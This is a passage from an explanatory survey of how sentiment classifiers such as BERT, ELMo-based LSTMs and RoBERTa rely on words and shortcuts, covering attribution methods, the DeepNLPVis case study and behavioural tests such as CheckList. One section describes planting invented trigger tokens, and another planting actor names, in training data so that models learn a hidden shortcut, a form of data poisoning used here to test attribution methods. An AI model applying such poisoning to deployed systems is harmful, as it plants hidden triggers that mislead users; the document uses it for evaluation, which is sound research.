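where $\mathrm{tf}(w)$ is how often the word occurs and the contribution is an average over the texts that contain it. A word that occurs 999 times needs only a third of the contribution of one that occurs 9 times to reach the same importance. The logarithm keeps very common words from dominating, and rare words with a large effect in a single text rank lower.

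The same kind of calculation finds phrases. For each word $i$ and layer $\ell$, DeepNLPVis estimates how much information about every input word $j$ is present in word $i$'s vector:

$$c_{ij}^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{MI}\big(w_j,\,h^{(\ell)}(w_i)\big),$$

where MI stands for mutual information. At the first layer, each vector contains information only about its own word. As neighbouring words take in information from each other, their lists of values become similar, and the program groups neighbours with similar lists into phrases. In one example, it found "the original" at layer 4 and "a good movie" at layer 7.

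For words that are not next to each other, DeepNLPVis estimates how much information passes from word $i$ at one layer to word $j$ at the next:

$$e_{ij}^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{MI}\big(h^{(\ell)}(w_i);\,h^{(\ell+1)}(w_j)\big).$$

It draws a curve for the strongest 5% of these links, and for others that help explain why a word's polarity or contribution changed. The display is therefore incomplete and favours links that fit an explanation of the prediction.

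These formulas use only a vector for each word at each layer and a way to run the rest of the network, which both LSTMs and transformers provide. They don't use attention weights or the internal parts of an LSTM. Dividing by a standard deviation also puts the changes on a common scale. Li and colleagues could therefore use one measure for LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers such as BERT. But a common scale doesn't make the scores faithful. Guan and colleagues checked their version on an LSTM trained to reverse strings made up of four letters, where it showed the expected reversal more clearly than gradients did. They judged this from pictures, and reversing strings is very different from classifying sentiment.

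### Planting a known shortcut

The "not good" example is easy to check because the classifier's rule is in plain view. Nobody can write down BERT's rule in the same way, so Bastings and colleagues gave it one that they knew. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the data and made them determine the label in three ways:

- **Single token:** one special token means negative and another means positive.
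- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They inserted the tokens at random positions in copies of real sentences, set the labels by the rule, and added the copies to the training data, which made it 20% larger. For the rules with two tokens, they also put single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a model could not infer the label from one special token alone.

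Then they checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. On test sets in which every sentence contained a shortcut, the BERT models trained with shortcuts were right at least 99.7% of the time, while a BERT trained on the original data was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. On ordinary SST-2 sentences, the original model's accuracy was 93.1%, and training with shortcuts lowered it by an average of only 0.6 points.

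A good attribution method should put the shortcut's tokens at the top of its ranking. For a shortcut of $k$ tokens, precision is the share of them among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. These are some of the results for SST-2, for BERT and for an LSTM that uses GloVe vectors:

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
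| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average (of logit) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline (of logit) | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline (of logit) | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
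| LIME, 3,000 copies, unknown-word token | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

On BERT, the simplest method, the length of the gradient, worked best and found nearly every planted token. Integrated gradients with the zero baseline, which the original paper suggested for text, missed a single decisive token in 71% of cases, and using 1,000 points on the line instead of 100 didn't help. Gradient times input and the averaged gradient also failed. A random choice from a sentence of 20 tokens would be right 5% of the time, so the methods that failed detect something, but far too little to find an unknown shortcut.

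Small changes in how a method was implemented greatly affected its precision. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length cut precision on BERT's single-token shortcut from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study by Pezeshkpour and others, which used averages, found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. For LIME, replacing the missing words with the mask symbol instead of the unknown-word token lowered precision on the context shortcut from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning trains the unknown-word token but never uses the mask symbol.

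The methods rank differently on the LSTM. Gradient times input did well, while the length of the gradient typically found only one of the two tokens in a pair. A method's success on BERT is therefore no reason to trust it on a classifier built on ELMo, which also consists of LSTMs. The test included neither ELMo nor RoBERTa.

These results come from one training run per model. The planted tokens also determine the label completely, whereas a real cue may only make one label more likely. Gradient length works well for finding shortcuts, but it has no sign, so it can't show which class a word supports. On the toy classifier, it would be 3 for "not" and 1 for "good".

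### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a more realistic cue, the names of actors in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, on IMDb reviews in which one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The planted names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews. Inserting the "bad" actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "good" actor's name into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%. The names strongly affected the model's predictions, but it still relied on the rest of the text.

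The researchers then compared the attribution scores of the "bad" actor with those of randomly chosen names in 1,000 positive reviews. LIME and the researchers' own method, which traces scores through the attention heads that most affect the label, both separated the two groups better than integrated gradients did. Their method needs one run of the model, compared with LIME's 3,000, but it may credit a full stop for information that the model collected there from earlier words.

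In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested attribution on SST-2 with GPT-2's internal features instead of words. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's vector as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any one time. They trained a small neural classifier on 116 of these features and scored each one with SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of gradient times input. Then they changed the features inside GPT-2 one by one and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

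The three methods agreed with each other fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. However, their scores had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, and did not predict the direction of those effects. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful. Part of the mismatch between scores and effects may arise because the scores explain the small classifier, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output, and a feature can matter to one but not the other.

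Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC is the probability that a changed feature gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that deleting a word changes many features slightly.

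Comparisons without planted cues rank the methods differently. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), exact Shapley values and SHAP did best on text, followed by gradients, and attention weights alone did worst. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attribution on Llama-3.1-8B by masking the highest-ranked tokens. Integrated gradients had a combined score of 61.6 on a question-answering dataset but only 11.1 on IMDb reviews, and all the other established methods also did much worse on the reviews. The paper attributes this to the sentiment of a review being spread over many tokens. With a planted shortcut, one or two tokens decide the prediction, so even a perfect score on it doesn't show that a method can divide the credit among the many words of an ordinary review.

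## Ambiguous and misleading words: BERT compared with an ELMo-based classifier

Li and colleagues used DeepNLPVis to look for words that misled two classifiers, one using BERT and the other based on ELMo, both trained on ordinary SST-2 data. No shortcuts had been planted, so they did not know in advance which words to look for. They concluded that BERT could distinguish the senses of ambiguous words and follow sentence structure, while the ELMo-based classifier relied more on individual words, some of them misleading.

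### Two classifiers and two experts

Both classifiers were trained on GLUE's 67,349 items. The BERT classifier was the usual fine-tuned model with 12 layers, and its reported test accuracy was 93.23%. The other was a four-layer BiLSTM, an LSTM network that processes a sentence in both directions, with ELMo vectors as extra input. Its accuracy was 98.28% on the training data but only 88.53% on the test data.

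One expert, with three years' experience in language processing, examined BERT, and another, with five years', compared the two models. Both had advised Li and colleagues on what the program should do. They found their examples by looking through the program's displays for anything surprising, and nobody measured how typical those examples are.

BERT's accuracy of 93.23% and the ELMo-based classifier's 88.53% very probably come from the 872 validation sentences, where they correspond to 813 and 772 correct answers. They don't fit the 1,821 test sentences unless they are averages over several runs, since 1,697 correct answers would give BERT 93.19% and 1,698 would give it 93.25%. Two other accuracies that the paper reports after repairs also fit 872 sentences and not 1,821, so they very probably come from the validation sentences too. If so, BERT was right about 41 more sentences than the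 ELMo-based classifier. That would be a lead of 3.4 standard errors if the two scores were independent, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

### "Like" and "care" in BERT

In BERT's middle layers, words such as "flick", "screen" and "filmmaking" contributed strongly to the predictions. In layers 11 and 12, "absurd", "laughs" and "charm" did so instead. The contributions of "movie" and "film" fell slowly until layer 10 and then quickly. The first expert took this as a sign that the early layers hold general knowledge of language and the last few adapt to the task.

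The expert had expected "like" to be marked as positive, but the program marked it as irrelevant to either class. DeepNLPVis groups the samples that contain a word by the context words most relevant to it. At layer 8 it found four groups for "like". Three had no clear polarity, and the fourth was negative, with phrases such as "feels like" and "looks like" near words such as "crap" and "criticizing". By layer 11, some of the neutral samples had joined the negative group, and others had formed a positive group with phrases such as "if you like" and "might like". The expert concluded that BERT can distinguish the preposition "like" from the verb.

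The groups show that the vector for "like" changes with its context. But a vector for one word also contains information about the sentiment of the phrase around it, as Slack and colleagues found, so "like" in "looks like crap" may count as negative because of "crap". To tell the two explanations apart, one would need sentences that would be grouped differently by sense than by sentiment, such as "it plays like a dream" and "I wanted to like it". The first belongs with "looks like" if BERT sorts by sense, but with "if you like" if it sorts by the surrounding sentiment. Li and colleagues don't report where such sentences fell.

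The word "care" counted towards the negative class, which also went against the expert's intuition. It appeared in phrases such as "care less", "nobody cares" and "who cares", and 191 of the samples containing it were negative and 100 were positive. The expert decided this was reasonable, since reviewers tend to use the word that way.

### The sentence about the sappy script

The expert also traced two whole sentences through BERT. One begins "if this sappy script was the best the contest received" and ends with the inference that the rejected scripts must be astronomically bad. At layer 6, "was the best the contest received" formed a single phrase, and the program marked it as positive because of "best". At layer 7, the phrase turned negative after receiving information from "if". Information from the second half of the sentence passed to the CLS token at layers 7 and 10, and BERT predicted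 the negative class. The other sentence begins "though the film is static", followed by praise for the director's intentions. At layer 8, information from "though" changed the opening clause from negative to positive, and BERT correctly classified the sentence as positive.

A program that only counts positive and negative words would classify both sentences correctly, so neither can establish Li and colleagues' claim, based on these traces, that BERT interpreted the structure correctly. The first sentence has three negative words ("sappy", "reject" and "bad") and one positive word ("best"), while the second has two positive words ("right" and "laudable") and one negative word ("static"). The expert was also unlikely to find failures because he looked through the predictions in which BERT was most confident, and those are usually correct.

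The second expert traced the sentence about the script again, this time in the ELMo-based classifier. Information moved mostly between nearby words, and the correct negative prediction came largely from "reject" and "bad". The expert considered this a weakness. It would be one on a sentence whose strongest words suggest the wrong sentiment, but here both classifiers predicted correctly and only their traces differed.

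### "Superficial" and "dvd" in BERT

To find BERT's weaknesses, the first expert looked at the most important words in samples that BERT had misclassified. "Superficial" was strongly negative through most of the network but turned positive in the last layer. He attributed this change to conflicting labels in the training data, where "a superficial way" was labeled positive and "the superficial way" negative. Such conflicts are to be expected when different people rate each phrase separately. But the training data also include a negative phrase about a subject "far too tragic to merit such superficial treatment", so one positive label is unlikely to have reversed the word's polarity.

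"Dvd" was strongly negative at every layer, although it expresses no opinion. It appeared in 39 negative samples and 14 positive ones. BERT labelled one of the positive samples negative, and the trace showed negative information passing from "dvd" to the CLS token at layer 10. The expert concluded that BERT had learned a shortcut from too narrow a set of examples.

This is plausible, but a search among positive samples that a classifier labels negative will pick out any word that counts towards the negative class, even if that word helps the classifier far more often than it hurts. Deleting "dvd" from the misclassified sample and running the same classifier again would test the explanation. If the prediction stays negative, some other word was responsible. "Dvd" may also carry information about sentiment. A reviewer who tells readers to wait for the DVD is advising them not to buy a cinema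 ticket, and if many of the 39 samples are of that kind, "dvd" is much like "care".

### What the ELMo-based classifier relied on

The most important words for BERT were mostly common ones, such as "laughs", "recommend" and "boring". The list for the ELMo-based classifier contained more rare words with strong polarity, such as "valiantly", "hypocritical" and "amateurish". The second expert saw this as a strength and credited ELMo's pretraining. ELMo also builds its input vectors from letters, which may help it connect "valiantly" with "valiant". But BERT splits many rare words into pieces, and a program that scores the pieces separately would rank those words lower on BERT's list regardless of what BERT had learned about them.

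"Deceptively" ranked as the classifier's most important positive word. The expert found it in 35 positive samples and only one negative, and called it a shortcut. The ranking favours frequent words, so "deceptively", which appears in 36 samples, needs about 1.8 times the average contribution of "love", which appears in 788, to outrank it.

Some of that contribution may come from neighbouring words. In layers above the input, the vector for "deceptively" in "deceptively amusing" also contains information about "amusing", and the program's noise could destroy information about both words. Li and colleagues found "amusing", "gorgeous" and "cleverest" among the context words and argued that these falsely supported a positive reading. Putting "deceptively" into neutral sentences would have shown whether the word changes the prediction by itself.

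In the samples the classifier got wrong, the important words included names ("laramie", "terry"), other words with no clear polarity ("movie", "yourself") and function words ("with", "in"). The expert linked this to an earlier finding by Guan and colleagues that LSTMs are poor at discarding uninformative words.

### Thirty-five samples from a few sentences

The ratio of 35 to 1 is weaker evidence than it looks because the samples are not independent. GLUE's training set has an average of about eight items for each training sentence in the treebank, and many of these items are contained in others.

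For example, the treebank divides a sentence about the film *Trouble Every Day* into phrases that include "mess", "plodding mess", "a plodding mess", "is a plodding mess" and at least three longer phrases containing the word. Two of those longer phrases differ from a shorter one only in punctuation. Readers rated all seven as negative, so seven negative examples of "mess" come from one reviewer's opinion.

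The treebank also has a sentence that ranks a film among "the cleverest, most deceptively amusing comedies of the year". It contains two of the three context words that Li and colleagues list, so its phrases are very probably among the 35 positive samples. About a dozen nested phrases can contain "deceptively", from "deceptively amusing" up to the full sentence, so three sentences like this would be enough to produce all 36 samples. Li and colleagues don't give the number of sentences, but there must be at least two, because "gorgeous" comes from another sentence, and the dataset also has a positive phrase about "a deceptively casual ode".

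This overlap makes a chance association much more likely. By Potts's count, 3,610 of the training sentences are positive and 3,310 negative. If "deceptively" had nothing to do with sentiment and occurred in just three of them, all three would be positive about 14% of the time. A treebank with thousands of rare words must contain many such coincidences. The overlap therefore supports the expert's suspicion that the association is spurious. It also suggests how the classifier learned it, since training on phrases repeats the same few judgments many times. The 53 samples with "dvd" probably overlap too.

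### Telling a shortcut from a genuine cue

The experts accepted some lopsided words and rejected others. A standard measure of how strongly a word $w$ goes with a class $c$ is pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{p(c\mid w)}{p(c)},$$

which is zero if the class is no more common with the word than without it. The values below take the overall shares of the classes from Potts's count of phrases and sentences, 55% positive and 45% negative.

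| Word | Positive samples | Negative samples | PMI with the larger class | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care | 100 | 191 | 0.54 | reasonable |
| love | 641 | 147 | 0.57 | should count for more |
| dvd | 14 | 39 | 0.71 | shortcut |
| deceptively | 35 | 1 | 0.82 | shortcut |

The two words that the experts called shortcuts have the strongest associations and are the rarest. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) uses these two properties to identify spurious words automatically. In IMDb reviews, "good" and "Nolan", the name of a director, are each strongly associated with one class, and the method separates them by frequency. But "amateurish" is also rare and presumably associated with the negative class, and a sentiment classifier should use it. The same rule that marks "deceptively" as spurious would also mark the rare opinion words for which the second expert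 praised the ELMo-based classifier.

Counts have to be combined with a judgment about meaning. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple linear classifier to each dataset, took the words with the largest weights and had two people mark each word as spurious or genuine. The two agreed on about 96% of words. Wang and Culotta then used pairs of closely matching sentences for each word to train a second classifier, which can sort unmarked words. Agreeing on isolated words is easier than agreeing on "dvd", though, because whether "dvd" is genuine depends on what the reviewers were recommending.

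*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) defines a genuine word as one that causally affects the correct label. In "Spielberg is a good director", "good" is genuine, but a BERT-based classifier may also give high attention to "Spielberg", which is not. The method collects words with high attention, then compares datasets and alters the words to find the spurious ones. "Deceptively" is hard to classify by this definition because "deceptively simple" can be praise, while "simple" alone may not be.

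Words such as "dvd" also affect few sentences, since the 53 samples are less than 0.1% of GLUE's training items. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text classifiers for shortcuts and tests whether those shortcuts cause the predictions. Nearly all of the ten leading features it lists for SST-2 consist of ordinary opinion words, such as "terrific", "perfect" and "stellar" for the positive class and "awful", "horrible" and "lazy" for the negative. One negative feature groups phrases such as "not enough", "too much" and "less than". A classifier can score well on SST-2 with cues like these, and a few rare misleading words will barely lower its accuracy.

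### Other differences between the two classifiers

The BERT and ELMo classifiers differed in more than their embeddings. Fine-tuning adjusted all of BERT's weights, while ELMo supplied apparently frozen vectors to a BiLSTM that had to learn the task. BERT was also pretrained on far more text. Architecture affects how easily information travels between distant words, which the traces of the "sappy script" sentence were meant to compare.

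Other experiments suggest that the embeddings account for only part of the gap. When Peters, Ruder and Smith gave both encoders the same classifier, BERT led by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 here. Their ELMo classifier also scored about three points higher than the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's errors involving names and function words may therefore come from this network rather than ELMo's embeddings.

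The second expert also blamed shortcuts for the drop from 98.28% accuracy in training to 88.53% in evaluation. Some of the drop arose because the evaluation used complete sentences, which are harder than the short phrases that make up most of the training items. A large network can also memorise its training items without any one misleading word being responsible. Li and colleagues give no training accuracy for BERT, so we can't tell whether its drop was smaller.

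### Repairing the classifiers

The first expert corrected two conflicting labels, one for a sample with "superficial" and one for a sample with the surname "attal". He also deleted "dvd" from all 53 samples and removed "subconscious", which had a similar bias. After another round of fine-tuning, BERT correctly classified eight samples it had previously got wrong.

This repair is the closest the case study comes to an intervention, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the edits. The expert changed the samples or their labels and then retrained the model. Retraining alone can change some predictions, and there was no comparison run on the original data. The eight samples also appear to be training samples, since DeepNLPVis displays the training set, so they don't show that BERT improved on new sentences. The paper reports no accuracy after the repair.

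The next repair addressed three words, "love", "little" and "bad", that contributed less than the expert expected in BERT's last two layers. He froze the fine-tuned model and added an adapter, a small trainable module, to the last four layers. The three words became more important, and accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%. But greater reliance on "love" is not clearly an improvement, since 147 of its 788 samples were negative and reviewers also use the word to describe plots.

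The second expert used knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output. The ELMo-based classifier learned to match BERT's probabilities, and its accuracy rose from 88.53% to 89.33%.

These gains of 0.69 and 0.80 points are about as large as the sampling error. The scores are consistent with an evaluation on 872 sentences, where the gains amount to six and seven sentences and the standard error is about 0.85 points for BERT's accuracy and 1.1 for the ELMo-based classifier's. On 1,821 sentences, the standard errors would be 0.6 and 0.75 points.

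Because each pair of scores comes from the same sentences, a fairer test is to count how many predictions changed in each direction. If the adapter corrected six errors and introduced no new ones, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time, compared with 18% if it corrected ten and introduced four. The paper reports only the total scores, not these counts. The repairs may have worked, but the accuracies are too close to confirm that the experts had found the causes of the errors.

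### Misleading cues in BERT and RoBERTa

This study did not try DeepNLPVis on RoBERTa. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, compared BERT and RoBERTa on misleading cues, but in causal reasoning rather than sentiment. Each item in COPA, the dataset they used, gives a statement and two possible causes or effects. For "The man broke his toe", the model should choose "He dropped a hammer on his foot" over "He got a hole in his sock".

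Some words occur more often in the right answers than in the wrong ones. In 55 of the 500 training items, "was" appeared in only one of the two answers, and that answer was correct 61.8% of the time. To measure how much such cues help a model, Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the answers without the statements. Without such cues, it should have been right half the time, but it was right 59.6% of the time.

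Of the 500 test items, they then counted the 190 that this model solved in all three training runs as having cues, and the other 310 as having none. For every training item, they also wrote a second statement that made the wrong answer right. Each answer in the resulting balanced data is correct once and wrong once, so its words alone don't predict whether it is correct.

| Model | Training data | Items with cues | Items without cues | Gap |
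|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | original, 500 items | 83.9% | 71.9% | 12.0 |
| BERT-large | balanced, 500 items | 76.8% | 72.8% | 4.0 |
| BERT-large | balanced, 1,000 items | 74.7% | 74.4% | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | original, 500 items | 91.6% | 85.3% | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | balanced, 500 items | 87.4% | 85.4% | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | balanced, 1,000 items | 88.9% | 89.0% | −0.1 |

BERT clearly used the cues. Its 12-point gap nearly vanished when balancing made them useless. The evidence for RoBERTa is less clear. The paper's abstract concludes that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on cues, but the results section reports "some reliance", and RoBERTa's gap of 6.3 points was statistically significant. An older method that uses only word-association statistics, and never trains on COPA, had the same gap (75.3% against 69.0%), so items with cues may be slightly easier for other reasons.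 Still, RoBERTa's gap disappeared after balanced training, which suggests that cues caused at least some of it.

When the amount of training data stayed the same, balancing raised accuracy on the harder items, those without cues, by only 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, far less than the variation between training runs. RoBERTa gained more when the training set had twice as many items. Reliance on cues does not require fine-tuning either. A linear classifier on frozen BERT-large vectors scored 80.5% on items with cues and 66.3% on items without them, a larger gap than the fine-tuned model's.

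RoBERTa can also learn a false cue for sentiment. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023), researchers filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review with "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. They chose these words because both were common and had similar vectors before fine-tuning. In a t-SNE plot of RoBERTa-base's vectors after fine-tuning, "book" appeared among genuinely positive words and "movie" among genuinely negative ones.

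In the filtered data, the cue always predicted the label, whereas only about three quarters of the SST-2 samples containing "dvd" were negative. The experiment shows that RoBERTa can learn a shortcut despite its stronger pretraining, but it does not show how often RoBERTa learns one from ordinary film reviews.

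## Testing classifiers on negation, contrast and other difficult sentences

The experts who singled out "dvd" and "deceptively" studied what happened inside two classifiers but never tested their explanations by giving the classifiers new sentences. Testing behaviour is simple in principle and doesn't require access to a model's vectors. A researcher chooses sentences with known right answers, runs the classifier on them and counts the errors.

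Inspection can make a classifier look better than it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which a model trained on BERT's vectors recognised names with a score of 96.7. But when Ribeiro and colleagues replaced one person's name with another in tweets, a BERT fine-tuned for sentiment classified some tweets differently. The choice of name still affected the sentiment classifier's output, even though the encoder had the information that the word was a name.

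Researchers get test sentences in three ways. Some collect real sentences that classifiers get wrong, which keeps the language natural but leaves the cause of each error uncertain. Others write templates and fill the gaps with many words, which isolates one construction but makes the text artificial. Still others change a real text just enough to reverse its correct label.

### Sentences that four classifiers all got wrong

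Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, trained four classifiers on each of six English datasets. They fine-tuned BERT, used ELMo with the attention network from the original ELMo paper, and added a BiLSTM with static vectors and a linear bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Dataset | Bag of words | BiLSTM | ELMo | BERT |
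|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA (news) | 40.9 | 48.7 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| OpeNER (hotel reviews) | 69.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 62.3 | 58.0 | 71.9 | 75.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 50.9 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| Täckström (product reviews) | 46.0 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 60.2 |
| Thelwall (short online posts) | 53.5 | 52.0 | 59.1 | 63.9 |

BERT did best on every dataset and led ELMo by an average of 3.4 points. The bag-of-words classifier's score of 50.9% on SST-5 looks odd, because it is almost level with ELMo and ten points above the Naive Bayes classifier that Socher and colleagues ran on the same task. Chance can't explain a ten-point gap on 2,210 sentences.

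All four classifiers failed on 1,113 test sentences. Barnes and colleagues read these and judged that 277, about a quarter, had wrong labels, which left 836. On SST-5, all four failed on 452 sentences, or 20% of the test set. If their errors had been independent, all four would have failed on only about 7%, so some sentences, or their labels, cause very different kinds of classifier to fail.

The researchers then marked each sentence for properties that might explain the error. A sentence could have several.

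| Property | Sentences |
|---|---|
| No opinion expressed | 214 |
| Mixed polarity | 185 |
| Unusual spelling or hashtags | 180 |
| Idioms | 132 |
| Negation | 97 |
| Knowledge of the world needed | 81 |
| Comparison | 68 |
| Sarcasm or irony | 58 |

These counts seem to cover all 1,113 sentences, because the 185 with mixed polarity include 34 whose labels the researchers rejected. Nearly a third of the mixed-polarity sentences contain a "but" clause. The counts don't measure how difficult each property is, because a common construction will turn up often among the errors even if classifiers usually handle it well.

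For negation, Barnes and colleagues compared the sentences that the classifiers got wrong with those they got right. The distance between the negating word and the opinion word hardly differed, averaging 2.7 words in the wrongly classified sentences and 2.5 in the correctly classified ones. The large difference was in whether the negation affected the opinion. In "I had never heard of the director, but the film is superb", a classifier can ignore "never" and still get the sentiment right. Such irrelevant negation appeared in 80% of the correctly classified sentences and 25% of the wrongly classified ones, so the odds of a correct answer are 12 times higher when the negation is irrelevant. The researchers suggest that classifiers learn to ignore most negation. They can't be ignoring all of it, since a fifth of the correctly classified sentences had negation that did affect the opinion.

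The 836 sentences can't be used to rank the four classifiers used to select them. Each of the four scores zero on the sentences from its own dataset, because only sentences it misclassified were included. A new classifier of the same quality would score above zero just by making different mistakes.

That problem affects the paper's own case study. Barnes and colleagues tested two versions of BERT on the 836 sentences, one trained on SST's sentences and the other on its phrases. Training on phrases raised accuracy from 23.0% to 31.1% overall and from 23.9% to 38.6% on negation, but lowered it from 20.8% to 18.8% on irony. The researchers concluded that phrase labels mainly help BERT learn how words combine.

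But the sentence-trained BERT was one of the models used to select the test sentences, and a footnote reports that it scored zero on the 361 from SST. The phrase-trained BERT got about 68 more sentences right in total. It could have gained all of them by getting 19% of those 361 right, and retraining BERT on the same training sentences might have produced part of that gain. On the ordinary SST-5 test set, which gives a fairer comparison, training on phrases added only about two points.

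### ELMo and sentences with "but"

About 210 of the 1,821 SST-2 test sentences have the form "A but B". A reasonable rule is that such a sentence has the polarity of B. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, tested whether ELMo makes it unnecessary to program that rule. They used a convolutional network with either static word vectors or vectors from ELMo, whose weights they also fine-tuned. They trained each version 100 times from different random starting points, because the static version's scores ranged from 83.5% to 87.2% across runs.

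For comparison they added the rule explicitly, with a method from earlier work by Hu and others. If the trained network gives sentence $x$ the label $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$, and gives it to the second half alone with probability $p(y\mid B)$, the corrected probability is

$$q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\,e^{\,C\,p(y\mid B)},\qquad C=6.$$

Suppose the network assigns "positive" a probability of 40% for a whole sentence and 90% for its second half. The correction raises the 40% to 99%.

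| Classifier | All test sentences | "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| Static vectors with the rule | 86.5% | 83.4% |
| ELMo | 88.9% | 86.5% |
| ELMo with the rule | 89.0% | 87.2% |

ELMo improved accuracy by 7.8 points on sentences with "but" and by 2.9 points overall. Adding the rule to ELMo made no significant difference, which suggests that ELMo's predictions already mostly followed the rule. These results are stronger evidence about contrast than the traces of single sentences in DeepNLPVis, because they come from about 210 sentences and 100 training runs.

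Krishna and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of every pair of words in a sentence. In fine-tuned ELMo, the words before "but" had vectors similar to one another, and so did the words after it. The pattern was weaker before fine-tuning and absent from the static vectors. They take it as a sign that ELMo learned the rule. The pattern shows that the vectors distinguish the two halves of the sentence, which a classifier would need in order to treat them differently. It doesn't show that the second half counts for more; the accuracies are better evidence of that.

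Many of the remaining errors were on sentences that human readers disagree about. Nine people rated each of 447 test sentences with "but" or negation as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). For more than half of the sentences, the average rating was between 0.1 and 0.9. ELMo was right on 87.6% of the 437 sentences whose average wasn't exactly neutral (about 54 errors), and on 93.1% of the 213 sentences whose average was close to 0 or 1 (about 15 errors). The static version was about six points behind on both sets, so ELMo's advantage didn't come from guessing well on ambiguous sentences.

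### CheckList's templates

Ribeiro and colleagues built CheckList, a method and program for writing tests in bulk. A user writes a template with gaps for, say, a negation, a positive verb and a noun, and the program fills the gaps from word lists. Some tests have a fixed right answer. Others change a detail that should not affect the prediction, such as a name in a tweet, and count a failure if the predicted class changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

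They ran the tests on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both fine-tuned on SST-2. The test inputs were sentences and tweets about air travel. The examples below are of the same types as theirs, and the figures are failure rates.

| Type of test | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly polar word | "The crew was wonderful" | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Negated negative word | "The seat isn't bad" | 13.2% | 2.6% |
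| Negation at the end | "I expected the meal to be terrible, but it wasn't" | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negation far from the positive word | "I can't say, after six flights this year, that the service is good" | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| Opinion that changed over time | "I once loved this airline, but now I can't stand it" | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| Writer disagrees with others | "My friends hate this airline, but I love it" | 38.8% | 30.0% |
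| Question answered with "no" | "Was the pilot any good? No." | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Different person's name | | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Different place name | | 7.6% | 6.4% |

BERT and RoBERTa had similar accuracies on SST-2, 92.7% and 94.8%, but RoBERTa did far better on the negation tests. Three commercial sentiment services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, did worse than both models on the two harder negation tests, failing at least 90% of the cases in each. In a five-hour session with CheckList, the team behind Microsoft's service found errors it had not known about, even though it already had its own tests for negation.

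Other results in the paper are less informative. BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with plainly neutral statements, such as one giving a company's nationality. SST-2 has no neutral class, so the researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" lay between one third and two thirds. Training a classifier to choose between two classes does not teach it to keep its predictions for neutral sentences in that range.

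The trouble with negation hardly shows in ordinary test data. About 18% of SST-2's validation sentences contain negation, and BERT's accuracy on these was 91.5%, almost as high as on the whole set. Barnes and colleagues' finding about irrelevant negation helps to explain this. If their shares of 80% and 25% applied to SST-2, BERT would be right about 97% of the time when the negation is irrelevant and 74% when it matters. This estimate is rough because their shares come from six datasets and from sentences that four classifiers all got wrong.

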